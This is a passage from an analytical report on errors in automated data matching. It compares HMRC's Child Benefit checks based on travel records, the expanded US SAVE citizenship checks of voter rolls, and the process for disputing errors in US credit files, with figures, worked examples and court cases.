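Claimants exposed the problem. HMRC handled 132 calls about the scheme in the week beginning 15 September and 1,131 in the week beginning 29 September. It had expected calls to rise as it opened more cases, and only realised it needed to act around the middle of October, when newspapers and MPs were also raising the matter. In the week beginning 20 October it opened 5,240 enquiries, more than in any other week, and then stopped opening new ones. It had received 40,537 matches in all, so more than 14,000 claimants were still in the queue.

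### Reconciling the counts

The reported number of wrong suspensions varies widely depending on who counted and when. HMRC revised its monthly figures after a quality review, and the next table compares its original figures with the revised ones in Marks's September letter.

| Position at | Eligible, as first reported | Eligible, revised | Ineligible, revised | Open, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
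| End of October 2025 | 3,673 | 2,500 | 600 | 20,800 |
| End of November 2025 | 14,994 | 10,800 | 1,000 | 12,000 |
| End of December 2025 | 17,048 | 12,800 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| End of February 2026 | 13,700 | 13,700 | 9,600 | 500 |
| 27 July 2026 | 14,400 | 14,400 | 9,300 | 100 |

The figure of 17,048, or 71 per cent, that Marks gave the Treasury Committee in January was too high. It led to headlines such as Civil Service World's *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error*. Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026) summarises a letter of 13 March in which HMRC explained the mistake. The count had included people whom HMRC had screened without ever opening an enquiry, so their payments had not stopped.

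The National Audit Office's press release for the audit, *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud*, gives a much lower number, saying that over 8,000 eligible claimants had their payments suspended without warning. This appears to be the 8,829 in the first table and to exclude the 5,327 people cleared by the late payroll check, whose payments HMRC had also suspended. Adding them gives 14,156, or 59 per cent, which is the better measure of how many people wrongly lost payments. It is close to Marks's figure of 14,400 three months later.

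The National Audit Office counted 9,010 ineligible claimants in April, while HMRC gives 9,500 for the same month. The figures differ mostly because the National Audit Office classified as open 507 cases that HMRC had decided against the claimant and then reviewed at the claimant's request.

Early counts were also misleading about fraud. In January, Marks reported that HMRC had so far found only about 5 per cent of the claimants ineligible, but noted that many cases were still open. Eligible people tend to answer quickly because they want their money back, while someone who has emigrated may never answer, so the ineligible cases close last. The revised ineligible total rose from 1,000 at the end of December to 9,600 at the end of February.

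The simplified payroll check and the telephone calls may have cleared a few people who really had left. HMRC also ends payments to people who do not reply, and Marks told the Treasury Committee that it deemed them to have left the country. Some of them may not have received the letter, as sometimes happened under Robodebt. The ineligible total has fallen by about 300 since March as claimants have sent in more evidence.

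### What claimants had to prove

In its first letter, HMRC told claimants that their payments had stopped and gave them a month to prove that they lived in the UK. It asked for bank statements, a letter from the child's school, a summary from the family doctor and return tickets, which a family that never boarded its flight would not have had.

People who had travelled to EEA countries received a 14-page form with 73 questions, 27 of them about their partner. People who had travelled elsewhere were asked 18 questions. HMRC introduced the longer form to identify people who had moved to Europe but kept their entitlement under the agreement on the UK's departure from the EU. It sent the form, without having tested it, to everyone who had flown to those countries, whatever their nationality. HMRC believes that most of the claimants received the longer form but could not extract the number from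 its records.

In late October and November, HMRC made mistakes easier to correct. It trained the temporary staff to run a simpler payroll check and automatically reinstated 5,327 payments by mid-November. A dedicated team took calls, and claimants could confirm their eligibility by phone without sending documents. Those who had not yet replied got another four weeks to do so. HMRC apologised and backdated the payments it restored.

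A family with two children would have gone without £44.95 a week, at current rates, while payments were stopped. HMRC could not tell the auditors how long reinstatement took on average. Of the claims it confirmed as eligible, it had settled 76 per cent by mid-November and 93 per cent by the end of December. In press interviews, some claimants called the demands for medical records and months of bank statements intrusive and the sudden loss of income distressing.

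The low number of complaints and small amount of compensation that HMRC pointed to are poor measures of the harm. HMRC had paid £3,200 to 51 people by April 2026, but claimants had to show financial loss or distress to receive anything. Complaints about Child Benefit did not rise even in October, when calls about this scheme peaked.

HMRC corrected its own decisions but may have left the travel records uncorrected. The process the National Audit Office describes ends when HMRC reinstates the payment, with no step for telling the Home Office that a journey never took place or that someone came home by ferry. A later search could therefore flag the same family for the same outward flight. Marks implicitly acknowledged this risk in the September letter, writing that HMRC was planning steps to avoid investigating people twice for the same absence.

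### HMRC's case and the relaunch

HMRC has a reasonable case for using travel data. It estimates that error and fraud in Child Benefit cost £270 million in 2024-25, or 2 per cent of spending, and unreported moves abroad are among the main causes. Its older methods caught few people who left without telling any part of HMRC. The obvious alternative is to ask all 6.9 million families to reconfirm their eligibility periodically, which would trouble far more people than the 0.3 per cent whom the first rollout affected. In the pilot, 61 per cent of enquiries found an ineligible claim, compared with 50 per cent in HMRC's other Child Benefit checks. The Treasury Committee did not object to HMRC pursuing fraud and error, and the National Audit Office said the experience should not deter HMRC from trying new approaches.

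HMRC calculates that the first rollout saved £60 million. That is roughly £6,300 for each ineligible claim, or more than four years of benefit for one child, so the total must include much more than one year's payments. HMRC had originally expected to save £128 million in the first year, based on a larger number of enquiries. It still has to work out what the repairs cost.

In March 2026, HMRC relaunched the scheme with 50 new enquiries a week, and a separate team checked how staff handled every case. The main changes were these:

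- HMRC checks payroll records before it contacts anyone.
- Claimants have a month to reply before HMRC suspends a payment, and those whose payments it suspends have another month before it makes a final decision.
- The Home Office's search includes ferry and Channel Tunnel journeys.
- HMRC removes Northern Ireland claimants who travelled to Ireland, and parents whose absence came before the child's birth.
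- Claimants no longer need letters from a school or doctor, and since April they have been able to send their evidence online.

The new form has 15 questions. It is a small change, but it lets claimants report that they did not travel as planned, which the flight data did not show. These claimants sign a declaration and send evidence of where they live.

By 27 July, HMRC had opened almost 4,100 enquiries under the new process and closed about 650. Almost half of the closed cases were ineligible, according to Marks, so even with the extra checks, slightly more than half involved people who were entitled to their benefit. The ineligible share will rise if those cases again take longest to close. The improved match still cannot establish residence without further enquiry.

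HMRC has since moved the scheme into normal operation and accepted all the auditors' recommendations. Marks now expects it to save less than the £350 million over five years that the government announced in 2024. To make up some of the difference, HMRC is discussing with the Home Office whether to search travel records covering a longer period, this time with a safeguard against flagging absences from before the benefit was awarded. The Public Accounts Committee, which scrutinises government spending for Parliament, has also opened an inquiry, *HMRC's anti-fraud intervention on child benefit* (2026), and took written evidence until 3 July.

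### Checking first, or asking first

Public criticism has concentrated on the payroll check, and restoring it was clearly right. HMRC already held the records, and claimants cleared that way would have had nothing to fill in. Running even the simplified version first would have spared at least 5,327 of the 14,156 people HMRC cleared, or 38 per cent. The figure could be higher, because some people with UK jobs had already proved their eligibility by the time HMRC ran the check. In *Child Benefit*, a written answer to Parliament, Treasury minister Tomlinson (2026) said HMRC could not completely separate the people cleared by payroll data from those cleared by their own evidence. In the pilot, experienced staff ran a stricter version of the check, which identified 527 of 1,938 eligible people, or 27 per cent.

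The payroll check was probably the best single check of the data, but even with it, most eligible people would still have lost their payments. HMRC would probably have prevented more of the harm by asking them before suspending payments. The 8,829 people whom the payroll check did not clear satisfied HMRC in other ways, and many could presumably have done so while still being paid. Moving the payroll check to the end did so much damage because families went unpaid until somebody looked at the evidence, even though HMRC could still use the same evidence in its final decision.

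Waiting costs money because some of the payments go to people who have left the UK. At current rates, paying 9,300 ineligible claimants for four more weeks would cost about £1 million if each had one child, or £1.7 million if each had two. HMRC could try to recover this as an overpayment, and even the higher figure is less than 3 per cent of the £60 million that HMRC says the rollout saved.

A month's notice doesn't help people who never see the letter, and eligible families still have to complete a form. The payroll check helps with both problems, but only for employees. It cannot show that a self-employed plumber or a parent at home with a baby still lives in the UK, and HMRC must not treat their absence from the payroll as a sign that they have emigrated. HMRC is looking at tax returns, other benefit records, credit reference data and the Home Office's data on people entering the country.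 The entry data would come closest to filling in the return journeys missing from the travel records, but most of this work is exploratory, and HMRC has not yet found another source that reliably improves its assessment of where people live.

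## Citizenship checks on US voters and the step for requesting more evidence

Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE) is a US federal service that government agencies use to check a person's immigration or citizenship status. US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), runs it. For most of its 40 years, agencies used SAVE to decide whether immigrants qualified for public benefits. In 2025, the Trump administration expanded it so that states could search their whole voter rolls for noncitizens, who may not vote in federal elections.

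By September 2026, SAVE had checked more than 65 million voters in 26 states and flagged 28,635 as potential noncitizens, according to government figures in WKNO's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026). Federal records can be out of date, so someone has to look for better evidence before acting on a flag. SAVE has long allowed local officials to ask federal staff to search further. Texas, Utah and other states asked the voters for proof instead, and some cancelled or restricted the registrations of people who did not answer.

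### From single searches to whole voter rolls

SAVE searches other agencies' records and keeps no data of its own, according to an issue brief from the Fair Elections Center, a voting-rights group. Before 2025, an official had to enter a number issued by DHS, such as the one on a naturalisation certificate, and could look up only one person at a time. USCIS (2025) noted when it announced the changes that most state and local agencies do not collect those numbers.

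USCIS stopped charging states for searches in April 2025, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. In May it connected SAVE to Social Security Administration records, which cover most Americans, including those born in the country. States could now search by Social Security number and upload many voters' records at once. In a November press release, USCIS (2025) said the last four digits would be enough. The law firm Greenberg Traurig puts the number of SAVE checks of all kinds at more than 205 million in 2025, compared with 25 million in 2024.

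### What a query sends and returns

Suppose a woman moves from Mexico to Texas, receives a Social Security number while she holds a green card, becomes a US citizen in 2015 and then registers to vote. The state uploads her first name, last name, date of birth and at least one identifying number. *SAVE Announces Options to Create Cases with Social Security Numbers* (2025), from the American Immigration Lawyers Association, lists these fields for a bulk query.

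The Social Security Administration compares the voter's details with its own record. It reports whether the number, name and date of birth match, and indicates whether she is a citizen or a foreigner. The League of Women Voters (2025), which is suing over the expansion, quotes this list from the agreement between the two agencies.

All three comparisons can succeed because the entry is hers. But if she never reported her naturalisation, the citizenship indicator may still date from her green-card years. An official could easily take the three matches as a sign that the whole response is reliable, when they show only whose record it is. Her problem differs from that of a mixed credit file, which contains another person's debts.

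SAVE also searches DHS immigration records, where her naturalisation should appear. If SAVE finds it, the state learns that she is a citizen, but if SAVE finds only her old green-card record, it identifies her as a potential noncitizen.

When SAVE finds no record under a Social Security number, it returns a separate response, according to USCIS's *Optimizing SAVE*, a notice to the agencies that use the service. The official can therefore see that the data is missing. According to Greenberg Traurig, the official should then resubmit the case with a DHS number or send the voter to the Social Security Administration to update the record.

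### Asking federal staff to look again

When SAVE's automatic search cannot confirm a person's status, the next step is *additional verification*. The local official sends the case back, with a copy of an immigration document if one is available, and USCIS employees search the records by hand. They might find a naturalisation file under a maiden name that the automatic search missed. The official waits for their answer before deciding. In the Dutch guidance's terms, this is requesting data, and it is better than accepting the flag or dismissing it on a hunch.

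According to the Fair Elections Center, the 2025 changes included a lack of manual review for searches by Social Security number. USCIS said in its notice that these cases would receive a standard SAVE response. Many wrong flags still reached the states, whatever review took place.

Staff time need not rule out manual review, because only the flagged voters need checking, not all 65 million. At half an hour each, 28,635 cases would take about 14,300 hours, or roughly eight people working for a year.

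Local officials also have their own evidence. In November 2025, Brianna Lennon, the clerk of Boone County, Missouri, learned that SAVE had flagged 74 voters there. She checked their registration forms, and the second had the initials of a member of her staff, who had helped the man register at his naturalisation ceremony. More than half of the 74 were citizens, according to ProPublica's *Not ready for prime time* (2026), an investigation with The Texas Tribune.

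Missouri had already told county officials to make flagged voters temporarily unable to vote before anyone had tried to confirm the flags. The investigation found that SAVE had wrongly flagged hundreds of voters across the state. Lennon did her check by looking at paperwork in her office, without new software or federal help, and the state could have asked for that check first.

### Citizens whose records missed the change

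For most voters, an old citizenship record does no harm. Someone born in Ohio in 1970 was a citizen then and almost certainly still is. But a record that correctly lists an immigrant as a noncitizen becomes wrong on the day they take the oath of citizenship, and each database stays wrong until someone updates it. This makes naturalised citizens exceptional cases for SAVE, although there are millions of them.

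People who became citizens through their parents are harder still to identify. A child with a green card can become a citizen automatically when a parent naturalises. In The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *The hunt for noncitizen voters in Georgia yields few results* (2026), Gabriel Sterling of the Georgia secretary of state's office noted that such people may have no certificate to prove their citizenship. La Nación's *Ciudadanía americana y nuevas reglas para votar en Texas* (2026), citing the broadcaster Telemundo, reports that USCIS has acknowledged that SAVE can wrongly flag them because federal records still list them as permanent residents.

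Additional verification might not help these voters unless the federal employee thinks to look for the parent's file. The first federal record of their own citizenship may be a passport application, so it matters whether SAVE can search passport data.

Even a passport holder can have trouble proving citizenship on demand. Anthony Nel, who was born in South Africa and became a US citizen more than a decade ago, was waiting to replace his expired passport when Texas flagged him. His local election office in Denton temporarily cancelled his registration, although the government had issued the evidence it was asking him to produce. "You should know that I'm a citizen, that the passport exists," he said in AP's *Trump administration promotes program to check voter eligibility* (2026).

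### Texas's check of 18 million voters

In 2025, Texas ran its roll of more than 18 million registered voters through SAVE, which flagged 2,724 of them, or about one in 6,600. The Secretary of State announced in October that counties would send each flagged voter a notice and cancel the registration if the voter did not respond within 30 days. A voter whose registration was canceled could have it reinstated immediately by showing proof of citizenship at an elections office or polling place.

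According to The Texas Tribune (2025), the state said it had told counties to treat the flags as "weak matches" that needed further investigation before any cancellation. But the state had not made an obvious check of its own, against records at the Texas Department of Public Safety (DPS). DPS issues driving licences, requires applicants to prove citizenship or lawful presence, and keeps copies of the documents. That autumn, The Texas Tribune reported that at least 193 of 565 flagged voters in seven counties had registered through DPS.

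The state sent the list to the counties without consulting those records. It asked DPS to check them about seven months later, on 4 May 2026, and DPS finished on 16 June. On 29 July, the state elections director, Christina Adkins, told counties to reinstate the voters whose citizenship the records had confirmed, The Texas Tribune reported from a recording of the meeting. The check took about six weeks, so doing it first would have delayed the letters only until around December 2025.

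Driving-licence files can also be outdated. In 2019, Texas used such files to question the citizenship of about 95,000 voters, many of whom had shown a green card to get their licence and naturalised afterwards. An old green card on file is therefore weak evidence that a voter is still a noncitizen, though a copy of a US passport is good evidence that a voter is a citizen.

Texas announced its results in September 2026. *Texas officials announce charges, investigations related to noncitizen voting* (Contreras, 2026) gives the two totals in the table, and the last row is the remainder of the 2,724.

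| Result of the Texas check | Voters |
|---|---|
| Confirmed as citizens | 578 |
| Referred for investigation of possible noncitizen voting | 117 |
| In neither group | 2,029 |

So SAVE was wrong about at least 21 per cent of the people it flagged. In 506 of the 578 cases, passport data reached SAVE only after the first check, according to La Nación. Repeating the search after the data arrived would presumably have cleared most of these voters without anyone writing to them.

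The 117 referrals, about 4 per cent, followed cross-checks with other agencies and passport information, according to Boston 25 News' *Federal charges announced in Texas are part of broader Trump focus*. They are requests to investigate, and some may lead to no further action.

The other 2,029 should not all be counted as confirmed noncitizens. Officials in several counties found that some had truthfully written on their applications that they were not citizens, but the county had registered them by mistake. In those cases, SAVE exposed the county's error. Others did not answer.

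Nobody has published a statewide total of the registrations that counties cancelled because of SAVE, or of the citizens among them. The 578 citizens are not a count of citizens whose registrations were cancelled, because some sent in proof before the deadline and stayed registered. State statistics are little help, because cancellations after an unanswered notice can go under a broad "investigation" code that also covers matters such as deaths and felony convictions. Texas recorded only eight cancellations for noncitizenship from January to July 2026, according to AframNews' *Harris County Voter Cancellations Triple as Election Nears* (2026), citing an analysis by the television station ABC13, but many of the SAVE deadlines had already passed in 2025.

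The outcome also depended on where a voter lived. La Nación reports that Hidalgo County cancelled 148 of its 149 flagged registrations, while El Paso County kept all 165, citing the federal ban on systematic removals in the 90 days before an election. In Fort Bend County, nine people who lost their registrations turned out to be citizens. They were reinstated only after the March primary, so they could not vote in it.

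### When a voter does not answer

Under Robodebt, and later in the UK's Child Benefit checks, officials treated a failure to reply as support for the original suspicion. Silence is likewise weak evidence of noncitizenship. A noncitizen may well ignore the letter, but so may a citizen who has moved, misunderstood it or lost the necessary papers. A survey by the Brennan Center and others, cited in Latina Lista's *The Supreme Court Case That Could Do What the SAVE Act Couldn’t* (2026), found that about 21.3 million voting-age citizens could not readily obtain a document proving their citizenship, and at least 3.8 million had none.

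Suppose 100 flagged voters include 40 citizens and 60 noncitizens. If half of the citizens send proof and no noncitizen replies, the 80 people who don't respond include 20 citizens. If the office cancels all 80 registrations, a quarter of the cancellations will be wrong, and these errors won't appear in its statistics.

A 2026 audit in Utah could not verify the citizenship of more than 5,000 registered voters, and fewer than 2,000 answered the state's letters, according to Human Rights Watch's *US* (2026). Many were older people who had not needed documents when they registered. In October, Utah sent ballots for federal races only to more than 4,000 voters who had not responded. They could still vote in state and local races by showing proof of citizenship in person on Election Day, but not by post, which is how most people in Utah vote.

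States have attached very different consequences to the same lack of proof.

| State | Voters | Position of a voter who had not yet given proof |
|---|---|---|
| Missouri | 74 in Boone County | Temporarily unable to vote |
| Texas | 2,724 | Registration cancelled after 30 days |
| Utah | More than 5,000 | Ballot for federal races only |
| North Carolina | Nearly 1,400 | Still able to vote |

North Carolina's rule is the safest for a citizen who misses the letter. However, the state sent its letters only two days before early voting began, and Human Rights Watch warned that they might lead people to wrongly conclude that they could not vote. Georgia's experience shows why an official should check the local file before sending anything. SAVE flagged about 2,500 people there, but the state found that most were already listed as pending because election officials had asked for more information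 about their citizenship, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution.

### Competing accounts of SAVE's accuracy

DHS calls the expanded SAVE "a single, reliable source" for checking citizenship (quoted in the League of Women Voters' 2026 complaint). Kansas's secretary of state, Scott Schwab, told a House committee that it was one of the most important tools states have. In Texas, a spokesperson for the secretary of state said early on that when counties found citizens on the list, "the process is working exactly as it should". That claim is fair when a county finds the evidence itself or the voter answers in time, but it does not cover citizens who lost their registration because they missed a deadline.

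The government's strongest figures are that SAVE flagged about 0.04 per cent of the 65 million voters it checked, and that the 578 known mistakes in Texas come to about one in 31,000 registered voters. But those rates include many US-born citizens, whom SAVE was unlikely to flag by mistake. If 1 million of the Texas voters were naturalised or had become citizens through their parents, and all the mistakes fell on them, the rate for that group would be about one in 1,700. An official deciding whether to cancel a registration needs to know the share of flagged voters who are citizens, which was at least one in five in Texas and more than half in Boone County.

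Adkins acknowledged that some of SAVE's information was inaccurate but told Texas counties that most of its data was consistent with DPS's records. This consistency is only limited evidence that SAVE is accurate, because both databases may still list a naturalised voter as a permanent resident.

DHS has corrected some of the faults. ProPublica found that it sent new information to at least five states after SAVE had misidentified voters. *Texas election chief questioned federal citizen roll tool* (Contreras, 2026) reported that Jane Nelson, then Texas's secretary of state, wrote to federal officials in April 2026 to make sure they were using the most accurate data. But in September, the groups suing over SAVE told the Supreme Court that the government had still not released an error rate. County officials need that rate to judge how much weight to give a flag.

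### The courts and the position at the end of 2026

In June 2026, federal judge Sparkle Sooknanan blocked the expanded system. She ruled mainly on how the government had combined and disclosed personal data, which she found broke privacy and administrative law, rather than on a measured error rate. Another judge ordered DHS to restore access for Florida, Ohio, Iowa and Indiana under an earlier settlement. In early September, Martinez (2026) reported in *Federal Appeals Court Declines to Revive DHS’s Overhauled Voter Database* that an appeals court had declined to lift Sooknanan's order. Later that month, the Supreme Court allowed the government to use the expanded SAVE again while the case continues.

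On 9 October, another federal court struck down a Justice Department policy of collecting state voter rolls, running them through SAVE and pressing states to remove people. The ruling did not cover checks that states such as Texas had run on their own, according to La Nación.

After the November midterm elections, the federal government dropped several related cases. The Justice Department withdrew its appeal over a list of more than 20,000 Californian voters it considered noncitizens, according to UA.News' *US Justice Department withdraws appeal over California voter rolls*. State officials had said the list contained numerous errors. The department also dropped an appeal over a DHS programme to find suspected noncitizen voters. A court had warned that the programme was highly likely to make mistakes because no federal database holds every resident's citizenship status.

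States could therefore still use the expanded SAVE at the end of 2026, under a temporary order. The Supreme Court scheduled a hearing in *Republican National Committee v. Mi Familia Vota*, a case about Arizona's rules, for 8 December. One question is whether a state may remove suspected noncitizens during the last 90 days before a federal election. If the court allows it, citizens with outdated records could lose their registrations when they have the least time to prove the mistake.

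## Disputing errors in US credit files

Americans have had a legal right to dispute what is in their credit files since 1970, when Congress passed the Fair Credit Reporting Act. Three *credit bureaus*, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, keep files on most adults in the country and sell reports from them to lenders, landlords and employers. The bureaus handle millions of disputes a year, but the people who investigate a dispute often have only part of the evidence.

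### From a lender's records to a loan decision

A bank or debt collector regularly sends the credit bureaus the balance and payment history of each account. Each bureau works out whose account it is and adds the information to that person's file. When the person applies for a car loan, a bureau runs the file through a scoring formula, often one from the company FICO, and the lender uses the score to approve or refuse the loan or set the interest rate. The score is a value derived from the source record, which is the bank's account.

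A credit score can be wrong even when the credit file is correct. For about three weeks in March and April 2022, a coding error caused Equifax to send lenders inaccurate scores. Equifax said the files themselves had not changed, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Equifax agrees to $100 million settlement over credit score errors*. Some scoring models had used the wrong date to calculate factors such as whether a borrower had been 60 days late on a credit card. ConsumerAffairs' *Equifax credit score settlement claims are due Dec. 28* (2026) reports that a federal regulator found more than 600,000 people had scores at least 10 points too low. A borrower who checked her file during those weeks would have found nothing to dispute. Equifax denies breaking the law, and a court will consider final approval of the settlement on 22 January 2027.

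Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that refuses someone because of a credit report must send a notice explaining that the person can get a free copy and dispute any errors, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, told a Senate committee. Once someone disputes an entry, the credit bureau has five business days to pass the dispute to the company that supplied the entry, along with all the relevant information the consumer provided. The bureau generally has 30 days to investigate. It must change or delete anything that proves inaccurate or incomplete, or that it cannot verify, and send the consumer the result. European law gives people a comparable right to have data corrected.

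The Act does not require the car lender to reconsider its refusal. The consumer can ask the bureau to tell recent recipients of the report about a deletion, but usually has to apply again to benefit from the new score.

### How a settled debt becomes code 106

Suppose a man owes $5,000 on a credit card and the card company agrees to accept $3,000 in full settlement. He pays, but the company keeps reporting $2,000 as overdue. He has the settlement letter, and he disputes the entry on Experian's website.

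The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates the credit bureaus, sued Experian in 2025 and described how the company handles such a dispute. According to the CFPB's *First Amended Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Redress, Disgorgement, and Civil Money Penalties* (2025), Experian's website has no option for a settled account and instructs people to choose "Account paid in full" whether they paid everything or settled for less. Experian converts that choice into code 106, which tells the card company only that the consumer disputes the account's status or history. Experian's staff use a more precise code for settlements, 010, when disputes arrive by post or telephone. Experian denies the allegations, and no court has yet decided whether they are true.

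Experian sends the code to the card company on a one-page electronic form through e-OSCAR, a web system that the credit bureaus share. The form contains the man's name, address, Social Security number and date of birth, and the account as Experian currently reports it. It sometimes includes a short description of the dispute, and Experian can attach his documents. The card company replies with a two-digit code to confirm the entry or to ask Experian to change or delete it. The two companies typically have no other contact about the dispute.

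If an employee at the card company receives code 106 without the settlement letter, she will probably open the account, see $2,000 outstanding and confirm the entry. She will have only compared the company's record with the copy in the credit file, without considering the man's payment.

The Act requires the lender to investigate too, and courts have said that this takes more than a cursory check of its computer records. In *Johnson v. MBNA*, a 2004 federal appeals case, the bank insisted that Linda Johnson was jointly responsible for a credit card account that she said was her husband's alone. Its staff had checked that her name and address matched the bank's system and that a code marked her as responsible, but they had not looked for the original application. The court upheld a $90,300 jury award against the bank.

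A consumer can also complain directly to the lender. Fratkin, in an article on credit disputes, calls this a direct dispute. It lets the man show the settlement letter to the company that wrote it. But he should also go through the credit bureau, because the Act generally lets consumers sue a lender over a poor investigation only if the lender received the dispute from a bureau.

### When the credit bureau has the documents

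Experian's agents are supposed to read a consumer's documents before sending anything to the lender. If the documents are conclusive, the agent can correct the file directly, which the CFPB says happens in a minority of disputes. Otherwise the agent should attach the documents to the electronic form, but agents sometimes don't.

The CFPB also alleges that Experian accepts lenders' answers that cannot be right. Some lenders reported an overdue amount larger than the whole balance, and others dated the first missed payment a month after the borrower had cleared the debt. In some cases, according to the CFPB, Experian applied preset rules to make the figures consistent without asking the lender which was wrong. An assessor looking at the account later would see nothing odd, although nobody had confirmed that it was correct.

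Staff at the credit bureaus have little time to review each dispute. ProPublica (2026) found that TransUnion had 171 workers handling disputes over 38 million entries in 2021. That is about 222,000 entries per worker, or almost 900 every working day, so TransUnion could only have processed most disputes automatically. It has since added staff but would not tell ProPublica how many.

Even when a person reviewed a dispute, they did not always correct the error. In the second half of 2020, lenders investigated disputes and told Experian that they had wrongly listed someone as a joint user on many accounts. Experian's software rejected some of the lenders' attempts to remove these names and sent the disputes to Experian's agents, who also left the names in place. The CFPB says this affected more than 1,700 files.

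Rebecca Sheppard, an accountant in Colorado, had documents showing that a $240,000 student loan on her file belonged to her former husband. Her score had dropped by about 85 points. She disputed the loan twice with the credit bureaus and then complained to the CFPB, and all three bureaus replied that they had verified the debt as hers. In December 2025 she tried again by certified mail, enclosing a letter from the loan's account manager that said she was not responsible. TransUnion replied by postcard that it believed the dispute had not come from her. She sued the bureaus in January 2026. If her account is right, someone at the loan company knew she was not responsible for the debt while the company's electronic record, or the bureaus' reading of it, still showed that she was.

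A missing account can be harder to fix than a false one. The Act lets consumers dispute an incomplete file, but it does not require lenders to report accounts. Kwami Abdul-Bey, an Air Force veteran in Arkansas, told ProPublica that the bureaus had wrongly deleted ten years of mortgage payments and that lenders then refused to refinance his home because his credit history was too short. After a reporter called his mortgage company, Wells Fargo, it apologised and promised to investigate.

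### What the FTC's studies measured

The best-known figures on how many credit files contain errors come from a 2012 FTC study. According to the FTC's follow-up report, 1,001 randomly selected consumers reviewed their reports from all three credit bureaus with a study associate who helped them find potential errors. The researchers encouraged them to dispute any error that could affect their credit standing. FICO rescored the reports, and the researchers compared each person's reports from before and after the disputes.

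| Result for at least one of the three reports | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Found an error that might affect their score | 26% |
| Obtained a change after a dispute | 21% |
| Saw their score change | 13% |
| Moved to a better risk tier | 5% |

A *risk tier* is a band of scores that lenders treat alike, so moving up a tier can mean a cheaper loan. The law firm Hunton emphasised the figures at both ends of the table in *FTC Study Reports on Inaccuracies in Consumer Credit Reports*, while the CDIA, the credit bureaus' trade association, cites the finding that "just" 5 per cent of people had errors that could cost them money. Both figures are accurate. Five per cent is a low error rate for a database, but if 200 million people have files, it is 10 million people.

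The study could not establish the true error rate because it measured errors partly by the outcome of disputes. An inaccurate entry counted as unchanged if the lender wrongly confirmed it, and an accurate entry counted as a successful dispute if the lender failed to reply and the bureau deleted it. The participants were also volunteers with expert help, which most people who dispute an entry do not have.

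In 2015, the FTC reported on 121 participants with at least one unresolved dispute. About 70 per cent of them still believed that something on their report was wrong, and half of those planned to give up. Some may have been mistaken, but the finding suggests that a dispute can end without the consumer seeing any reason to accept the result. InsideARM's *Follow-Up Study on Credit Report Accuracy* notes that this was the last of six studies Congress had ordered. In the same year, more than 30 state attorneys general secured reforms from the credit bureaus. *Automated Injustice Redux*, a 2019 review by the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, found that people were still struggling to get errors fixed.

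### Mixed files and common names

In July 2026, a jury awarded Ronald Garcia Delgado $95,000 because Experian had mixed his son's bad debts into his credit file. According to Consumer Justice Law Firm (2026), which represented him, Experian had linked them by their shared first name and address, although they were born 24 years apart. Lenders refused him credit several times. Equifax and TransUnion had kept the two men's accounts separate.

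The electronic dispute form works poorly for this kind of error. If Experian asks a lender to verify one of the son's accounts, the lender may truthfully reply that the debt exists, that the balance is right and that a man of that name at that address owes it. The lender can catch the mistake only by comparing birth dates or Social Security numbers. Deleting the account is not enough unless someone also separates the two files.

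The best-known case about matching people by name alone is *TransUnion v. Ramirez*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 2021. Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car in California in 2011. TransUnion's report to the dealer included an alert that his name matched names on a US Treasury list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other people with whom Americans may not do business. TransUnion had compared only his first and last names with the list. The dealer refused to sell him the car, and his wife bought it in her own name.

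Suppose 1,000 Americans share a first and last name with one man on the list, who lives abroad. A rule that compares only names will wrongly flag all 1,000. If their birth dates are spread evenly over 50 years, or about 18,000 days, each has about a one in 18,000 chance of sharing the listed man's exact birth date. Requiring the birth date to match too would cut the expected number of false alerts from 1,000 to about 0.06. If a listed person's name were unique, a match on the name alone would be good evidence.

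The rule works only if a name identifies one person, so people with common names are exceptional cases, like naturalised citizens in SAVE. They also cannot fix the problem by disputing an account with a lender, because TransUnion, not a lender, created the alert by matching names.

The case covered 8,185 people with misleading alerts in their files. TransUnion had sent the reports of 1,853 of them to businesses during the period at issue. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that only those 1,853 had suffered a harm concrete enough to claim damages in federal court over the failure to ensure accuracy. The other 6,332 could still ask TransUnion to correct their files, but the ruling weakened the incentive to find such errors before a lender sees them, when a correction does the most good.

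### Complaints and enforcement in 2025 and 2026

A consumer whose dispute fails can complain to the CFPB, which forwards the complaint to the company and requires a reply. The CFPB received about 5.8 million complaints about credit reporting in 2025, according to its *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026). Of the complaints the CFPB forwarded, companies closed 40 per cent with non-monetary relief, usually a change to a credit report, and 51 per cent with only an explanation.

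The three credit bureaus behind that average behaved very differently. ProPublica found that Experian resolved nearly 20 per cent of complaints in the consumer's favour in 2024 and less than 1 per cent in 2025. TransUnion's rate began falling in the summer of 2025 and had roughly halved by October. Equifax showed no similar decline. One person in Texas complained to all three about the same fraudulent account, and only Equifax gave relief.

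The bureaus blame a surge in illegitimate complaints, which would lower the share that succeed even if the bureaus fixed every genuine error. But total complaints to the CFPB only roughly doubled from 2024 to 2025. If complaints about Experian also doubled and every extra one was baseless, the share that succeeded would have fallen from 20 per cent to about 10, but it fell to less than 1. TransUnion said it had begun sending poorly documented third-party complaints to an internal channel. Some of those may have led to corrections, but the results are not public.

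Enforcement may explain part of the difference. In January 2025, days before the change of administration, Equifax agreed to pay $15 million and reform its dispute process under an order from the CFPB (2025). It promised not to rely on faulty information from lenders or automatically dismiss repeated disputes. The order did not specifically cover complaints made through the CFPB, so it cannot fully account for Equifax's higher rate. The CFPB approved a similar action against TransUnion in 2024 but never brought it.

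The CFPB has since pulled back from much of its enforcement. It dropped six cases involving the Fair Credit Reporting Act but kept the one against Experian, according to Mondaq's *Credit Reporting*. Money Talks News' *Trump’s CFPB Closed 86% of Its Open Supervisory Actions* (2026) reported that the agency closed 1,327 of its 1,552 open supervisory actions against financial companies of all kinds between July 2025 and June 2026.

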